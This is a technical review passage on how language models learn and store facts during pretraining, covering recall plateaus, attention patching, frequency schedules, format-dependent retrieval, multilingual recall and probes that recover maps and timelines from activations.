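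Recall may stall because the model needs repeated evidence. After a single biography of James Frida Zhu, nothing shows that his major is a lasting fact about him rather than a random word. Alternatively, the evidence may already be sufficient, but the network can't use it because the error from predicting the attribute value doesn't reach the part that should store the fact.

### Attention patching

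In the recall circuit, later attention carries the requested attribute from the last token of the name to the point of prediction, and training sends the error back along the same path. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output $o$ of one attention head and the error signal that reaches the vector $h_i$ at token $i$ are

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i V h_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \alpha_i V^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}$$

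where $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the head pays to token $i$ and $V$ is a matrix of parameters. Suppose the attention to the end of the name rises from 0.01 to 0.5. For the same error at the output, the signal that reaches the name becomes 50 times stronger. Until then, most of the signal goes to words like "holds a degree in", which are the same for everyone and can't identify a person.

To test whether a missing recall circuit causes the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved it at several points. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention patterns in every layer with those that a saved reference model produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including its feed-forward layers. If the missing circuit causes the plateau, attention patterns from late in the reference run should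 help the new model learn faster.

When a new model was trained with attention patterns taken from an earlier model after its plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. Patterns from during the plateau helped more the later they came. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were clearly worse than those of an untrained network. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so names get a share of it. In the first phase of training, attention shifts towards the words that identify the type of attribute, because these are enough to learn the general distribution of values. Measurements showed that attention to the name was low in this phase and rose throughout the plateau.

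The circuit that gathers the pieces of a name formed within a few hundred steps, so the slow part seems to be the later attention that retrieves the attribute. The name circuit may have formed unusually quickly here. Each person's training biographies used only 20 of the 25 templates, so recognizing the name also helped the model predict which sentence would come next.

The measurements of attention are only correlational, and high attention to a token has no effect if the vector there carries nothing useful. The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it tests how changing the attention affects learning. However, the reference model had trained on the same people, so its attention patterns might carry some information about them. This is less of a concern because when the team later trained a finished model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that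 the circuit works for names in general.

The patched model trained on the same biographies as the original, so the biographies must have contained enough evidence about each person for learning to begin. Too little repetition therefore can't directly explain the plateau, but it can explain why the circuit takes so long to form. Attending to a name helps only if the model has already learned something about that person, and it has little chance to learn about someone who rarely comes up. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, so the advantage of attending to names emerges more slowly.

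### A simpler model with the same plateau

A mathematical model shows that a plateau can arise even without a shortage of evidence. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied prompts that contain one subject and one relation among irrelevant words. The answer depends on both, and each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers. Their model has a single attention layer without the usual softmax function, and every word has a vector at right angles to all the others. The score for an answer $a$ then reduces to a sum over the words $z_k$ of the prompt:

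$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_k v(a, z_k)\, u(z_k)$$

Here $u(z)$ is how strongly the model attends to word $z$, and $v(a,z)$ is how strongly that word supports answer $a$. A softmax at the end turns the scores into probabilities.

The two weights for a word are multiplied together, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both start near zero, they grow very slowly at first and then faster. With $R$ equally common relations and $S$ equally common subjects, each relation appears in one of every $R$ prompts and each subject in one of every $S$. When there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for relations receive a stronger signal and grow first.

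Nichani and colleagues proved that recall stalls in this way when $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, there are enough irrelevant words, and the starting weights are small enough. At some point in training, the weights for subjects are all still close to zero, but the predictions nearly match the overall distribution of answers for the relation. If the model is asked for the capital of France at that point, it gives the capital of a random country. It later learns the subjects too, and the loss falls to zero.

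In a test of this result with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at $\ln 32 = 3.47$, stalled at $\ln 8 = 2.08$ and then fell to zero. The proof would require at least 128 subjects in this case, so the plateau also occurs outside the proof's conditions. A version with ordinary softmax attention and random word vectors behaved similarly.

The proof assumes that each update uses the average loss over all possible prompts, so every fact contributes to every update, and gaps between mentions of a person cannot cause the plateau. It comes entirely from the small starting weights and the weaker signal for each subject. This supports the view that optimization itself can stall. The order in which the weights grow also fits the patching results, where attention went first to the words for the attribute type and later to the name. But the model has no feed-forward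 layers and every name is a single token, so it leaves out much of the recall circuit in real transformers.

### Skewed frequencies and a smaller start

If the circuit works for everyone once it has formed, a few very common people might be enough to build it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others. The $i$-th person appeared with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

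where $\alpha = 0$ makes everyone equally common and $\alpha = 1$ gives a steep distribution known as Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At higher values it grew longer again, probably because the model began to overfit to the most common people.

With 64,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common 1,000 account for about 26% of the biographies, or 17 times their share under a uniform distribution. The rarest person appears only 31% as often as under a uniform distribution, which is about 10 times over the default run instead of 32. Skewed data slow learning after the plateau because the average loss over everyone depends increasingly on the rare people, and the model has few chances to learn about them. More skewed data therefore gave the best final result when the plateau took up much of the training, either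 because there were many people or the run was short.

Changing the distribution during training avoids this trade-off. When the model trained on a subset of the people first, then on all of them equally, the plateau ended sooner and the model learned more than with any of the fixed distributions, especially when there were many people.

In one comparison, which used 128,000 people, this schedule reached an accuracy of 95%. The researchers also trained a model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 98% of their attributes, which is only 63% of the attributes of all 128,000, so the schedule's advantage didn't come from ignoring part of the population. The advantage is also good evidence that the circuit is shared. If the model had to collect enough evidence about each person separately before it could start learning about them, training on some people first wouldn't help with the others.

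### Confident errors about unseen people

The shared circuit also produces answers about people the model has never trained on. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 such people at successive checkpoints. Without information about a person, a model can at best match the baseline. Shortly after the plateau, however, the loss on these people rose above the baseline, at about the same time as the model began to recall facts about people in the training data.

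A loss above the baseline means that the model is overconfident. If it gives one randomly chosen major a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other 99, its average loss is 5.2, compared with 4.6 if it gives all 100 the same probability. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its confidence gives some indication of whether it has learned an answer.

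Zucchet and colleagues and Nichani and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for different stages. In Nichani and colleagues' mathematical model, it refers to the plateau, when the guesses are wrong but the probabilities correctly reflect the model's ignorance of the subject. In Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiments, it refers to the overconfident errors that begin once the plateau ends.

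These errors make it harder to teach the model about new people later. When the team trained a finished model further on new people only, the model's recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Because the attention patterns stayed stable, the researchers attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers. A small feed-forward network without attention, trained to link random vectors to labels, showed the same behaviour.

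### Do later checkpoints learn new facts faster?

If a recall circuit has to form first, a model should get better at learning new facts as training goes on. Published results seem to conflict on whether this happens.

Zucchet and colleagues divided 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on one group after another. Each group was easier to learn than the last, probably because the attention patterns kept improving, until the falling learning rate slowed learning. In the fact-injection experiments on OLMo, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found that the gain per exposure was no larger at later checkpoints, even when all of them used the same constant learning rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues concluded that later checkpoints of OLMo learn new facts less well (*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, 2024).

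| | Stage of training | Surrounding text | Measure | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | From random parameters | Only biographies | Loss on each new group | Learn faster, until the learning rate decays |
| Chang and colleagues | 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | Ordinary pretraining text | Gain right after an exposure | About the same |
| Kim and colleagues | About 0.5 to 3.1 trillion tokens | Biomedical abstracts | Gain left at the end of further training | Learn less |

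Kim and colleagues used an extended version of the same invented passages. They mixed these into about 210 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, and trained checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo on the result. Seventy passages appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and sixty appeared once. The team then measured by what percentage the average log probability of the test items had moved towards zero. The result depended strongly on the learning rate:

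| Maximum learning rate | 0.5T tokens | 1.5T | 2.3T | 3.1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.0004 (main setting) | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |

The results conflict less when compared at the same number of training tokens. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens. In Kim and colleagues' main setting, the gain had also hardly changed by that point, and most of the decline came later.

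The learning rate explains much of the rest. OLMo's own rate had fallen from about 0.0004 early in training to 0.00023 at 1.5 trillion tokens, and it kept falling after that, so raising it back to 0.0004 is a bigger jump for a late checkpoint than for an early one. With a rate of 0.0001, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the first. The unfamiliar text also contributed. Replacing the abstracts with ordinary web text shrank the gap between the first and last checkpoints from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4.

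The two studies also measure gains at different times, one right after an exposure and the other at the end of training, after any forgetting has occurred. With a constant learning rate, later checkpoints in Chang and colleagues' experiments forgot some material faster, although the last checkpoint was slower to forget items that required combining several sentences. For the material forgotten faster, a later checkpoint could gain as much from each exposure and still retain less at the end of training.

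Kim and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which new facts overwrite what the model has already stored. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of stored vectors, $c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_m v_m$. They averaged the coefficients over many tokens, rescaled them to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which they call knowledge entropy. It fell during pretraining, so the model relied more on a smaller set of vectors. The gradient for each vector is proportional to its coefficient $c_i$, so new facts would change the same few vectors again and again.

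Knowledge entropy was closely correlated with learning across checkpoints (0.94), but any two quantities that both decline during training will be correlated. A better test strengthened the least active half of the coefficients in the final checkpoint, which improved learning and retention, though not to the level of earlier checkpoints with similar entropy. The same change made earlier checkpoints perform worse. Low entropy may therefore make large updates more harmful, but it didn't prevent the last checkpoint from learning well at a low learning rate.

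The improvement in the biography experiments probably happens earlier, while the recall circuit is still forming. Chang and colleagues didn't study very early training, but they suggest that the erratic results from their earliest 1-billion-parameter checkpoint may mean that smaller models need more training before they can learn facts reliably. Kim and colleagues report that OLMo got better at learning new facts until roughly 0.5 trillion tokens into training, and that Pythia, whose training ended before that point, showed a similar rise. They attribute this to parameters still being close to their random starting values, so it isn't direct evidence about recall circuits. Together, these results suggest that learning new facts becomes easier early in pretraining, then stays about as easy, and becomes harder late in training if the learning rate is high.

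### Signs of a plateau in natural pretraining

A plateau is much harder to detect in ordinary pretraining. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and in the finished model. For 47 of the facts, the answer was a person, such as a book's author. The other 113 were mostly about places, but some were about languages or sports. They counted the model as correct if it ranked the answer's first token above all others.

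Accuracy first reached 80% at about 105 billion tokens for the mostly place-based facts, but not until about 290 billion for people. From around 270 billion tokens, the right name was among the ten most probable answers much more often than it was first, so the model had narrowed down the candidates but hadn't yet ranked them correctly. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people's names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

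This delay isn't clear evidence of the plateau seen in the biography experiments. If the model lacked a circuit that all facts share, it would do poorly on places as well as people, but it was already good at places. The model could instead lack circuits that only certain relations use, or the delay could arise because each name is rare and has many plausible alternatives.

The same study traced which attention heads contributed to the answers. It counted heads as general if they contributed across whole sentences, and as specialized if they contributed mainly to the answers for one relation or one fact. Most of the heads active early in training were general, and many specialized ones appeared later. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, while the share that were general fell from 83% to 55%. But the specialized heads were unstable. For those tied to single facts,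 the overlap between the finished model and the last checkpoint before it was only about 0.2, which makes it hard to tell when a lasting recall circuit had formed.

Any shared plateau may also have ended before the first of these checkpoints. Web text mentions some people and places far more often than others, and moderate skew shortened the plateau in the biography experiments. Recall of individual facts also begins to improve at different times, which smooths the average. Finding a plateau in natural text would require checkpoints from the first few billion tokens. It would also require a separate no-knowledge baseline for each relation, because accuracy stays near zero both while a model is learning how common each answer is and while it is stuck knowing only that.

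## Whether a fact learned in one form is available in others

Each emergence time in the earlier sections depends on the one form of test used to measure it. A model might complete "The capital of France is" correctly long before it can judge whether "The capital of France is Paris" is true or false. In that case, the model doesn't acquire the fact at a single moment. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for such differences in Olmo 3 checkpoints and found them in about half of the cases they could test.

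### Six question formats

They used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, the cities where companies have their headquarters and the instruments that musicians play. They tested every fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, at 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. A hundred checkpoints come from the main stage of pretraining and are about 14,000 steps apart. Two come from shorter stages that follow it, and three from versions trained to follow instructions.

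For each fact and format, the team took the probability $p$ of the first token of the right answer, corrected it for the chance level $c$ as $(p-c)/(1-c)$, and averaged the result over the wordings. Fact $f$ emerges in format $t$ at $E(f,t)$, when this score first exceeds 0.6. The format emerges at $E(\cdot,t)$, when at least 25% of the facts pass this threshold.

If all formats draw on the same stored fact, the model should be able to produce it in a given format as soon as it knows the fact in some other format and can use the format in question. This is the co-emergence hypothesis:

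$$E(f,t) \le \max\Big(\min_{t' \ne t} E(f,t'),\; E(\cdot,t)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the deadline for the model to produce the fact in the second form. Multiple choice emerged at step 99,000, so if the model first knows the capital of France at step 70,000, as a plain completion, its deadline for multiple choice is step 99,000. Passing at that checkpoint would be consistent with the hypothesis. Fill-in-the-blank emerged at step 70,000, so if the model first places a landmark in the right country at step 113,000, in multiple choice, its deadline for filling in the country as a missing word is step 113,000. Doing so only at step 400,000 would be inconsistent with the hypothesis.

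| Format | Example | Format emerges at step | Facts that met the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 868,000 | 41.9% |
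| Verification | Is the statement true or false? | After the main stage | 65.3% |

Of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 were testable, and 47.9% of these missed the deadline. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, 50.3% did. The rule for excluding cases favours the hypothesis because it leaves out 175 failures in which, by the deadline, the smaller model could no longer use the format or no longer knew the fact in any other format. Counting them would raise its failure rate to about 55%.

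When the model knew a fact as a plain completion, it met the deadline in each of the other formats 62% to 94% of the time. When it knew a fact in one of the two multiple-choice formats, it met the deadline in each of the other formats, excluding verification, only 3% to 42% of the time.

### Thresholds and the skill of using a format

That asymmetry could arise even if the model stores each fact only once. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right country for a landmark and 0.02 to each of three wrong countries. The fact fails the threshold of 0.6 when tested as a completion. If the model instead chooses among those four countries in proportion to these probabilities, it picks the right one with probability 0.30/0.36 = 0.83. This is 0.78 after correcting for guessing, so the fact passes. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing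 one.

The rule for when a format emerges creates further failures. A format counts as usable once 58 of the 230 facts pass. If the model already knows 150 facts in other formats by then, and only 58 of them pass in the new one, the other 92 miss the deadline, even if they pass at the next checkpoint. In negative multiple choice, about 80 of the 191 tested facts met the deadline, not many more than the 58 needed for the format to count as usable. The headline rate also treats a fact that emerges one checkpoint late the same as a fact that never emerges.

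Changing the threshold made little difference to the smaller model, which failed in 50.9% of cases at 0.4 and 49.2% at 0.8. The larger model failed less often at the higher threshold, in 44.7% of cases at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8, although the strictest threshold left only about two thirds as many testable cases.

Elhelo and colleagues also ran an analysis without a threshold, splitting the variation in the log probability of the right answer into a part due to the fact, a part due to the format and an interaction between them. They argue that there should be no interaction if all the formats draw on a single store and differ only in difficulty. The interaction was significant at every checkpoint, and its share of the variance rose from 4% early in pretraining to 10% at the end of the main stage and 23% in the finished model. This is better evidence than the count of missed deadlines, but a ceiling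 effect can also produce an interaction. Once the model is almost certain of every answer in an easy format, those log probabilities can barely rise further, while those in a harder format still differ between well-known and obscure facts.

Some formats also require a skill unrelated to the fact. In lettered multiple choice, the model has to connect an answer such as "Paris" with the letter beside it. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, used this format to test ten checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy showed no clear improvement over the run, and the last checkpoint scored 25%, the level of guessing. The researchers then briefly trained each checkpoint on other multiple-choice questions. Accuracy now rose steadily across the checkpoints, reaching 58% at the last. The training questions included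 science, so they may also have taught some content. But the last checkpoint scored 46% without this training when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers themselves instead of the letters. The model had therefore learned much of the knowledge before it could use it to answer lettered questions.

### Removing the parameters behind one format

To find out whether different formats rely on different parts of the network, Elhelo and colleagues searched for components that matter for one fact in one format only. They used finished, instruction-trained models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each pair of fact and format, they trained a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones that switches individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons off or leaves them on. The training minimized

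$$L(m) = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta L_{\text{spar}}$$

The first term is low if switching off the selected components makes the right answer no more likely than chance (necessity). For the second, the researchers replaced the subject's name with meaningless letters, then copied in the selected components' activations from a run with the real name. This term is low if copying the activations restores the right answer (sufficiency). The third penalizes any effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format (specificity), and the last keeps the number of selected components small.

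In the representative case, which tested official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, switching off the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the name. These results come from wordings not used to train the masks, so the components aren't tied to one exact prompt.

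The procedure kept the components for different formats separate, because each mask had to avoid any component already chosen for the same fact. Without this rule, two formats still shared, on average, only 5% of the neurons that either used, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store a fact at least partly separately for each format. They argue against a common store with one reading mechanism per format, because damage to the store would then affect a fact in every format, and damage to a mechanism would affect every fact in its format. This rules out a simple common store, but not one with many routes out of it, each used for particular facts in particular formats. They reply that such a route already encodes which fact it serves, a definition that largely removes the difference between storage and access.

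The search also selects for the separation it finds, so in a highly redundant network it might be able to separate almost any two groups of prompts. One could check this by splitting the wordings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and searching for components that matter for only one of them. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many such sets of components a single format has.

A further experiment showed that a model could often still retrieve a masked fact. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, masking reduced correct direct answers about landmarks by 20% to 72%, but reduced correct answers that followed written-out reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Masking the components for a different format impaired reasoning more than direct answering, which suggests that reasoning uses components from several formats.

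The masks can't directly explain the missed deadlines because they come from different models, and the team trained the masks only on facts that those models already handled well in every format.

### Varied wording and later extraction

Experiments with invented facts can separate storage from access more clearly. In a 2023 study that preceded their work on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested the models on the other half.

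When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models reproduced it almost perfectly but could hardly answer questions about it. Average accuracy was 9.7%, and the correct answers were mostly birth dates, which always came first in the biography. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. When only the wording varied, accuracy was 41%, and when only the sentence order varied, it was 70%.

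Linear probes showed that the model stored facts differently depending on whether it had seen one biography per person or several. When the model had trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole sequence of preceding details, not to the person. When it had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them. Later training on questions couldn't correct how the model had stored facts from single biographies.

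A fact seen in only one form can still become available in others if the model sees other facts in varied forms. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining also worked, with 86.6% accuracy on the rest. The benefit of variation also appears in newer models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, which also linked varied examples to less forgetting, compared strict scoring with scoring that accepts approximately correct answers. The two scores differed by 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

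A model can also fail to answer only because it can't retrieve a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the same set of capitals. One copy trained on them in five forms, including questions and commands, and the other only as statements. Both copies then trained on 1,000 other, invented capitals, always as statements like "The capital of X is Y," and learned to complete the statements for nearly all of them. But after the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had trained on, the copy trained on five forms was right 97.7% of the time and the other 0.0%.

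The facts were nevertheless present in the second copy. Replacing one internal vector, at the last token before the answer, with the vector from a statement prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Accuracy still reached 95.1% when the replacement came from a prompt about a different country, so the replacement couldn't have supplied the answer.

In these statements, the name comes just before the answer, so the model can link the two directly. In the single biographies, most facts came after several others. This may be why a change at retrieval was enough in one experiment, while the other needed different pretraining text. Jang and colleagues trained finished models further on artificial facts, so their result shows that a model can fail to access a fact it has learned, but it doesn't show how often this happens in pretraining.

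### The same facts in twelve languages

Translating a question changes almost all of its words, and often those of the answer too. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained mostly on English. The checkpoints ran up to step 400,000 (1.7 trillion tokens).

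Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000, or 209 billion tokens, and barely rose after that. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, it levelled off much lower and much earlier, typically before step 2,000. At step 400,000, the model answered only 210 of the questions correctly in Arabic. Accuracy kept rising for longer in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet with English. It did not in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, so script seems to matter more than language family.

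Consistency with English is the number of facts that the model gets right in both languages, divided by the number it gets right in at least one:

$$\text{CO}(l) = \frac{N(\text{right in } l \text{ and in English})}{N(\text{right in } l \text{ or in English})}$$

If the model recalls 960 facts in English and 210 in Arabic, and all 210 are among the 960, consistency is 210/960, or 22%. Consistency can't rise much unless Arabic accuracy does. In the data, consistency and accuracy moved together in every language, because the model usually also recalled in English the facts it recalled in another language.

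Frequency explains much of why the model recalls some facts and not others. Across all languages, the correlation between the share of facts recalled and the logarithm of the number of documents that mention both subject and object was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000. Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts in each language. These cutoffs classified 60% to 84% of the facts correctly, but those percentages can be misleading. In Arabic, only one of the 210 recalled facts lay above the cutoff of 3,485 documents, so predicting that the model recalls nothing would have been almost exactly as accurate.

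Liu and colleagues attribute most of the recalled facts below the cutoffs to transfer from English. The model's internal vectors for these questions were closer to those for their English translations than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. This suggests transfer, but many of the facts concern continents and religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. A clear gap in similarity appeared only after about 50,000 steps, but in Arabic, Greek and Korean the model recalled more than 60% of these facts within the first 20,000. Some transfer probably occurs, but showing how much would require changing the English text and measuring the effect on other languages, which the study didn't do.

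### Reporting an acquisition date

Describing when a model learned a fact requires at least two dates. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that could be used to set them, although the study tested only finished models. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply it in response to at least one of two prompts that include the original Wikipedia passage up to where the fact appears. It "knows" the fact if it can answer all four questions about it, two asking for the object and two for the subject. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but couldn't recall roughly 26% to 34% without writing out their reasoning.

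Part of that gap follows from the definitions. If a model passed each prompt 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two prompts 99% of the time, but all of four prompts only 66% of the time. A study of checkpoints should therefore report when the model first passes in any of a fixed set of formats, when it first passes in all of them, and when it first passes in each one.

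Researchers who report when a model learned a fact should also report the format, wordings, language and threshold they used, and when the model became able to use that format. Checkpoints give only a range for the date. If a model fails a test of the fact at step 85,000 and passes at step 99,000, it crossed the threshold between those steps, and it may fall below it again later. Researchers can guard against brief crossings by requiring a pass at several checkpoints in a row. They should also publish the full curve of log probabilities, so that others can see whether the log probability started rising late or rose slowly.

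## How maps and timelines form inside models

Researchers have used linear probes to recover rough world maps and timelines from models trained only on text. A probe reads the model's activations directly, so its results don't depend on the format of a question, as they do when a test asks the model questions. Word statistics explain a large part of these maps. Researchers know very little about when the maps form during pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from finished models and from small models trained on artificial data.

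### Reading coordinates and dates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark used the ridge-regression probe from the first section to predict dates as well as coordinates. They scored it on names that it did not train on:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for name $i$, and $\hat{y}_i = a_i\hat{W}$ is the prediction from the activation $a_i$ at its last token. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average position $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

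Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets and tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives $R^2$ at a layer 60% of the way through the network. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
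| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The fit improved smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This rise shows how a finished model processes a name, not how the model changed during training. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference to the fit, so the model seems to work out a location even when the prompt doesn't require one. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit clearly worse.

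The nonlinear probe barely outperformed the linear one. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for nonlinear probes in two models with less than 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Longitude is hard for a linear probe to predict because it wraps around the globe. Points at 179° east and 179° west are only 2° apart, but the probe has to put them at opposite ends of its scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also reports signs that models encode longitude nonlinearly.

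### Model size and uneven maps

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the test of places worldwide on many smaller models, including the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT families. Even tiny models produced a recognizable map, and the fit improved steadily with size. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more numbers to predict from. To check whether this explained the improvement, they doubled the length of the vectors by repeating their contents. The fit became slightly worse, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

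As models grew, the error fell on every continent but became more uneven across countries. Godey and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It depends on relative differences, so it can rise even when every country improves. For example, if the error falls from 10 to 2 in one country and from 20 to 8 in another, the second country's error goes from twice the first's to four times.

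Locations tended to have smaller errors if their country's name appeared more often in a sample of Pythia's training text. The correlation was mild, and it wasn't statistically significant in the smallest model. The researchers counted country names because many place names are ambiguous. For example, a search for the Swiss town of Fully also finds the word "fully". A place's population didn't correlate with its error.

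### How text comes to contain a map

A model can learn roughly where places are without reading their coordinates. Texts about neighbouring places tend to mention the same languages, weather and institutions, and a text about one place often mentions its neighbours. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out the geometry these patterns should produce, starting from static word vectors, which reflect only which words appear near each other.

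Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their overall probabilities. The association between the two words is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The association between two words is zero if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products approximate these associations. Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is that the association between two months, years or places depends only on how far apart they are in time or space.

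Consider four months, January, April, July and October, with invented numbers.

| Months apart | Appear together, relative to chance | Association $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 times | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.50 times | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.22 times | 0.2 |

In calendar order, the associations form the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1.0 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 1.0 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

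To find the vectors, one breaks the matrix down into its eigenvectors, the independent patterns that it consists of. The pattern $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has the largest eigenvalue, 2.0, but it is the same for every month and so can't tell them apart. Next come $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both with an eigenvalue of 0.8. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives every month two coordinates:

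- January: (0.63, 0)
- April: (0, 0.63)
- July: (−0.63, 0)
- October: (0, −0.63)

The months lie on a circle in calendar order, although the input recorded only how often pairs of words appeared together. The last pattern, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, has an eigenvalue of only 0.4 and adds a smaller distortion.

With more months, the patterns become waves around the year, and the slowest waves are the strongest. Years form an open curve instead of a circle because they don't wrap around. For places, the strongest patterns vary gradually across the map. A linear probe can add up these patterns to recover a date or a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error of a probe using the $r$ strongest patterns shrinks roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many patterns for a timeline and four times as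 many for a map.

The predicted shapes appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest components resembled those of a theoretical model in which association depends only on distance. The match isn't perfect, since the curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length.

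The circle of months survived even when the researchers set every association between two months to zero. Other words also depend on the season. "Ski", for instance, appears more often with "December" than with "August", so the words that months share can reveal their order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

Barenholtz found similar indirect clues to geography. In GloVe word vectors, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those of western places were closer to the names of American universities. A minor poet's birthplace might appear in only a few training sentences, but thousands of ordinary words contain some evidence about where a town is. Learning a map may therefore depend less on the repetition of any one statement than learning a single fact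 does.

### Countries and centuries instead of positions

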